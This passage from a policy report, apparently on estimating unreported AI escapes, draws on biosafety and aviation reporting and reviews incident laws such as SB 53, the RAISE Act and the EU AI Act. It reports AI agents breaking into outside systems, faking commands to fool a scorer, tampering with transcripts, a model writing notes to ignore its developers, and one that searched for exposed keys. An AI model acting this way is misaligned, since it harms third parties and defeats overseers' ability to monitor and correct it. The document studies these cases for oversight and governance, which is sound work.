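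Other comparisons are about danger and don't help estimate how many failures go unreported. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, compares warnings about superintelligent AI with concerns about experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. Both fields could risk catastrophe and still have very different reporting rates.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) rejects the idea that her field behaves like the AI industry. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, she retells the year's AI incidents as a satire about leaking virus laboratories whose owners regulate themselves and keep announcing more leaks. She writes that real virology is regulated at the institutional, local, federal and sometimes international level, and that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks".

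If she is right, AI companies probably report a smaller share of their accidents to outsiders than virology laboratories do, and a multiplier from virology would be too low for AI. Her objection is strongest against the argument that AI escapes must be rare because select agent laboratories have low infection rates. Licences, inspections and the FBI back the reporting rules at those laboratories, and AI companies have nothing comparable.

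It is weaker against the other laboratory figures, because few of them come from tightly regulated virology. The 1951 survey covered ordinary American laboratories decades before the select agent programme, and the United States had no nationwide rules for laboratories holding such pathogens until that programme began. Regulation also doesn't guarantee reports, as the Belgian labour ministry's experience shows.

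Another objection is that there are few AI developers. The Belgian survey averaged over 119 institutions, so one unusually secretive laboratory had little effect on the result. When one AI company decided to search its transcripts, its known incidents rose from zero to three in about a day. In such a small group, the average reporting rate can change as soon as one company changes its policy.

The best compromise is to take the method from epidemiology, use laboratory and hospital figures for staff behaviour until someone surveys AI staff, and estimate detection from searches and seeded tests at AI developers. Neither field has a figure for outside reporting that deserves much confidence.

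### A checklist for judging an estimate

These questions apply to any published figure for unreported escapes, including one calculated with the formulas given here.

1. What counts as one case? Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the question in a fixed form: among these subjects that have this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur in this period? For example: among test runs with a working internet connection, how many affected an outsider's system without permission between January and June 2026? If an estimate can't answer a question that specific, it may be mixing escapes with failed attempts.

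2. What is the denominator? Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that a basic measurement problem could undermine the new incident reporting laws. A rate needs the number of runs, and the cases must come from those same runs. Comparisons between companies need extra care if they use public databases, which overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents.

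3. Where does each probability come from? The estimate should say whether each one is a measurement from AI testing, a figure from another field or a guess, and which stages it covers. A guess is acceptable if the author labels it. In the coccidioidomycosis model, three of the multipliers had no published value.

4. What depends on what? Cases may share a fault, two lists may draw on the same transcripts, and a developer that is poor at one stage may be poor at the others. An estimate that assumes independence should show how much the answer changes without it.

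5. When did someone make the count, and when did each developer last search? If the most recent months look safest, ask for the figures without them.

6. How wide is the range, and what does it include? A single number is not enough. The lower end can't be below the number of known cases, and the upper end should allow for chance as well as for doubt about the multiplier. If the upper end is more than 100 times the lower one, the honest answer is that nobody can yet estimate the total.

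## Reporting arrangements that would shrink the gap

Laws, incentives and outside checks can change each of the four probabilities in the formula. In the invented example, staff noticed 60 of 100 escapes, reported 45 of them internally and sent 18 to an authority, which published nine. These figures give an idea of how much each change could add.

| Change | Published cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
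| None | 9 |
| Staff report every escape they notice | 12 |
| Someone notices every escape | 15 |
| The authority publishes every report | 18 |
| The organisation sends every internal report to the authority | About 22 |
| All three reporting stages become perfect | 60 |

Improving outside reporting would bring the largest single gain, because that stage had the lowest share. But even perfect reporting would leave out the 40 escapes that nobody noticed. A reporting law would cover those only if it also required organisations to search for them.

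### The select agent programme and Texas A&M

American laboratories in the select agent programme must notify the programme as soon as they discover a theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen, and must send a written report within seven days. A release includes any escape past the primary barrier and any exposure of a worker, so the duty applies even if nobody falls ill. The law allows civil fines of up to $500,000 for an institution, before adjustment for inflation, and the programme can stop a laboratory's work altogether.

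Even with these rules in place, Texas A&M University failed to report incidents on time. In February 2006 a researcher there caught brucellosis after helping to clean a chamber used for infecting mice with airborne *Brucella*. Doctors diagnosed the disease in April, but the university did not tell the programme. The Sunshine Project, a small campaign group in Austin, then requested the university's records under the Texas public information law. The university reported the infection in April 2007, a year after the diagnosis. In June the group revealed that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported those results either. CDC suspended the university's select agent work, and in 2008 the university paid a $1 million fine.

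People at the university had detected the infection, but the case dropped out at p₃, the stage that the mandatory report was supposed to protect. Outsiders learned of it only because a public university has to release records on request. AI companies have no such duty, and California has exempted the incident reports they file with the state from its public records law. An outside group therefore couldn't use the Sunshine Project's method on an AI developer.

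Reports from laboratories across the country rose afterwards. CDC staff counted 16 reports of losses and releases in 2004, 128 in 2008 and 269 in 2010. The scandal may have contributed, but the rise had begun before 2007, and over the same years the programme explained more clearly what laboratories had to report. Better reporting probably accounts for most of the increase, because nearly all the additional reports must have been about events that made nobody ill. The same staff counted only 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, slightly more than the official figure of eight given earlier.

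### Canada's annual figures

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act has required licensed laboratories to report exposures to the Public Health Agency since December 2015. The requirement covers ordinary hospital and university laboratories as well as those with the most dangerous microbes. The agency publishes an analysis every year, so this arrangement improves p₄ as well as p₃.

Laboratories reported 46 exposure incidents in 2016, 89 in 2018 and 42 in 2020. The early rise could mean that laboratories were still learning about the law, and the later fall coincided with the closure of many university laboratories during the pandemic. Nobody can calculate how much the law raised the probability of reporting, because there is no comparable national count from before it. The law helps estimation mainly because the agency asks the same questions every year and knows how many licences are active,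 so analysts can calculate a rate and see whether the types of incident or the delays discussed earlier are changing.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Neither system collects many reports of near misses. Aviation collects many through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding their clearance in the same way. They had told their company, but there was no established way to warn other airlines.

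The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect such reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA took over. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA also agrees not to impose a penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

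The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that protection can raise p₂ for events that would otherwise leave no record. But NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Those were mostly ordinary service failures, but the figure is a reason not to leave all detection to software.

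An AI version could let an engineer at a developer or a testing firm send a short report to an outside body that has no power to punish anyone. Removing names, as NASA does, would work less well than it does in aviation, because thousands of flights are alike, while an unusual escape may point to one company and one team.

### Current duties to report AI incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are both law and set nearly the same reporting rules. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In Europe, the AI Act creates the duty to report,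 and a voluntary code of practice gives the details for developers of the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
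| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymous yearly totals from 2028 | No duty to publish reports |
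| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

A critical safety incident in the state laws is any of four things:

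- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

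The European definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks that involve the model.

### Which of the 2026 cases would have counted

None of the nine incidents counted earlier clearly meets the American definition. Nobody died or was hurt, and no known damage came close to $1 billion. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

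The fourth trigger, deception, arguably applies. Two weeks after the hearing, METR published evidence that at least 20% of the agents it studied had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. But the faked commands were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person. The law also doesn't define a "materially increased" risk. A careful lawyer could argue that the trigger applies or that it doesn't, which makes it a weak basis for a reporting duty.

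The deception trigger excludes the other cases more clearly. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, but Anthropic found that they never tried to conceal evidence of what they had done, so it would have had nothing to report under this trigger. AISI's agent deceived the maintainer of a software project, but the law covers only deception of the model's developer.

| Case | California and New York definition | European code |
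|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No, according to California; arguable because of the faked commands | Probably yes |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No | Probably yes |
| OpenAI's break-in during Irregular's test | No | Probably yes |
| OpenAI's two events in May | No | Probably not |
| AISI's case | No | Probably not |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | No |

It is very uncertain whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that it normally runs before a release. A company could argue that neither had to be reported. If the code does apply, Anthropic's report was due by 29 July, a day before it published, because it had found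 its first three incidents by 24 July.

California's first yearly summary could therefore show no critical safety incidents for 2026, a year with at least nine published escapes. That would badly mislead anyone who read the summary as a count of escapes.

California's governor had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required a report when a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That requirement fits the Hugging Face attack better. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, says that choosing the narrower law was a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

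Without a report to work from, the state has had to investigate. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that the attorney general opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed details of its security. In November the attorney general sued, alleging that the company had stonewalled the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*) and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An inquiry like this can reveal more about a known incident, but it is a slow and expensive way to find unknown ones.

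### Federal bills

No federal law requires AI developers to report escapes. As of 4 December 2026, the three main proposals in Congress were the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the most likely of the three to raise the detection probability, because an on-site evaluator could see transcripts that nobody had reported. For now, companies are beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump has laid out, according to Duball.

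### How wide a duty should be

A law raises p₃ only for the escapes it covers. If c is the share of escapes covered, then

p₃ = c × (share reported under the law) + (1 − c) × (share reported voluntarily).

In the invented example, organisations voluntarily send 40% of internal reports to an authority (p₃ = 0.40). Suppose 90% comply when the law applies. If the law covers none of the escapes, as is apparently true of California's for 2026, p₃ stays at 0.40. If it covers two-thirds of them, the share of the nine incidents that the European code might cover, p₃ rises to 0.73 and the published count from nine to about 16.

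Reporting every episode would take a lot of staff time. Companies and researchers were reportedly looking into tens of thousands of episodes in September. If a developer had 30,000 a year and each report took two hours, writing them would occupy about 30 full-time staff, and the authority would need many more people to read them. Serious cases would also be easier to overlook among so many reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes how to sort incoming incident reports among the design choices California already faces.

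A two-level reporting duty would avoid most of this burden. Developers would report each external escape within days, whatever harm it caused, and send only totals for near misses and internal escapes. Every three months, large developers must already send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They could include the totals in that summary.

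A report under the state laws must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to include when or how the developer discovered the incident, so an analyst couldn't calculate how long discovery took or distinguish chance discoveries from those made through systematic searches. An authority that wanted to estimate the total number of incidents would also need the number of runs, the test environment, and the date and coverage of the last transcript search.

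*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes a related proposal that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. SB 53 requires developers to keep information for five years only if they redacted it from a published document. A developer could delete its old transcripts without breaking that rule, and then nobody could search them again.

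### Penalties for silence and protection for people who report

Consider an organisation that cares only about money. It will report an incident if

cost of reporting < d × F,

where d is the chance that someone exposes its silence and F is what that exposure would cost. If only the fine matters, F under SB 53 is at most $1 million. A company that expected a report to cost it $5 million in lost business would stay silent even if exposure were certain. In practice exposure also brings lawsuits and bad publicity, as it did for Texas A&M, so F is larger than the fine. But d may be small for an escape that the victim has not noticed.

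Confidentiality affects the other side of the inequality. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which makes filing one less damaging to the company. That should raise p₃, but it lowers p₄. Publishing each case without the company's name after a fixed period would recover some of the loss in p₄. Yearly totals recover less because an analyst can't match them to individual cases on other lists.

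Fining companies does little for an engineer who fears losing a job, and punishing engineers for causing an incident gives them a reason to hide it. The aviation rules suggest a sensible policy of forgiving honest mistakes that are reported promptly and punishing deliberate violations and failure to report. Legal protection can't remove every fear, but it can give someone fired for reporting a way to challenge the dismissal.

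SB 53 includes some protection of this kind. It bans retaliation against covered employees and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

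The protection is narrow, though. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people it protects. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their report must concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and most of the 2026 escapes would probably not qualify.

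The law also protects reports only if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, which matters after the OpenAI dismissals. Nor does it cover staff at an outside testing firm, unless the firm trains such models itself, and five of the nine incidents happened in Irregular's tests. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of law, but an escape that no law requires anyone to report may not be a violation. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

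### What companies have promised

OpenAI introduced its own disclosure process on 16 September and published six new incidents the same day. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then put on one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them.

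This should raise p₂ and p₄, and the first six cases suggest that OpenAI is willing to publish minor ones. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from its developers. In another, a model searched public code for other people's exposed access keys. Only the second looks like it could be an external escape as defined here, depending on whether the model used a key it found.

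The third track is the weakest. External escapes nearly always involve another organisation, so the cases that matter most for this estimate are the most likely to have no fixed deadline. OpenAI also chooses the track, and legal or security reasons can delay publication further. The company faces no penalty for missing its own deadlines. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

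Anthropic has said it will publish regularly on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It has also set requirements that outside testing firms must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. These requirements could prevent some escapes, so a later fall in Anthropic's count might reflect a real decline. To judge whether it did, outsiders would need to know how thoroughly Anthropic was still searching for escapes.

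### Six days at OpenAI

An outside investigation can check the company's account and possibly find cases the company missed. METR's work at OpenAI mostly checked the company's account. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis.

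The agreement of 29 July limited the investigators to seven questions, such as which models took part, in what order the agents acted, and whether they hid their actions. It did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, so the investigation could add much detail about one incident but was not designed to find others. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, except the general terms of the agreement. As a useful safeguard, the investigators could state whether they thought something important was missing.

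The investigators worked from data that OpenAI gave them and could not search its systems directly or run the research model. For the first two of their three visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They got a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board, only for the last visit. The original plan was for two days on site. An investigation that short would have missed much of what happened, even with capable investigators and helpful staff.

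Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It lasts eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows staff to share confidential information. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, before the investigation started. This is direct evidence, though from only one case, that preparing for an outside check can raise p₁.

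The most useful right for estimating the total number of escapes would be for investigators to choose transcripts at random from everything the developer holds and publish how many contained an escape. Jackson and Ford quote METR's Ajeya Cotra as arguing that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. A legal right of access would also prevent a company from inviting investigators only when it expected a good result.

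### Why the count rises first

Most of these measures would make the published record look worse at first. Suppose that, of 100 escapes in a year, 10 are serious and 90 minor, and the public learns of six serious and three minor ones, as in an earlier example. The next year, after a new reporting law, it learns of eight serious and 24 minor ones, so the published total rises from nine to 32.

The mix of severity helps to explain the rise. If reporting had stayed the same and escapes had become 3.6 times as common, the 32 cases would include about 21 serious ones, but they include only eight. The public learned of 60% of serious escapes in the first year. If that share has not fallen, there were between 8 and 13 serious escapes in the second year, compared with 10 in the first. Chance could easily move such small numbers by a few cases either way, but there is no sign of a large increase in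 serious escapes. Select agent reporting after 2004 followed a similar pattern, with many more reports but few infections.

The share of cases that outsiders find first can also help show whether a rise in known cases comes from better detection or more escapes. Hugging Face, for example, detected and shut down the intrusion by itself before OpenAI linked it to the company's own tests, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. Suppose known cases double from 20 to 40, and outsiders found ten of the first 20. If they find ten of the 40, the developer has probably improved its own detection. If they find 20, escapes have probably become more common. This works only if outsiders search about as hard in both years. Researchers began looking for traces of AI agents on other people's websites in September 2026, so a rise in outside discoveries since then could come from the extra searching.

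The delay between an event and its discovery also helps show whether a rising count reflects better detection or more escapes. This works only if the analyst counts events by the date they happened. Otherwise the six incidents that OpenAI published in September, some of which happened the previous October and January, would make September look unusually dangerous. The analyst can then compare, from one period to the next, the share of events that developers discovered within, say, 30 days, leaving out events less than 30 days old. If that share rises, detection has improved. If it stays the same while the count rises, more escapes are the likelier explanation.

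Seeded tests give the most direct answer, because they measure detection separately from the number of real escapes. If a developer's search finds 40% of planted cases and four real ones, the estimated total of real escapes is ten. If the next year's search finds 90% of planted cases and nine real ones, the estimate is still ten, although the number found has more than doubled. The planted cases have to be equally hard to find in both years, and the people who improve the search should not know what they look like. A regulator could require the test every year and publish the result beside the number of real escapes found.
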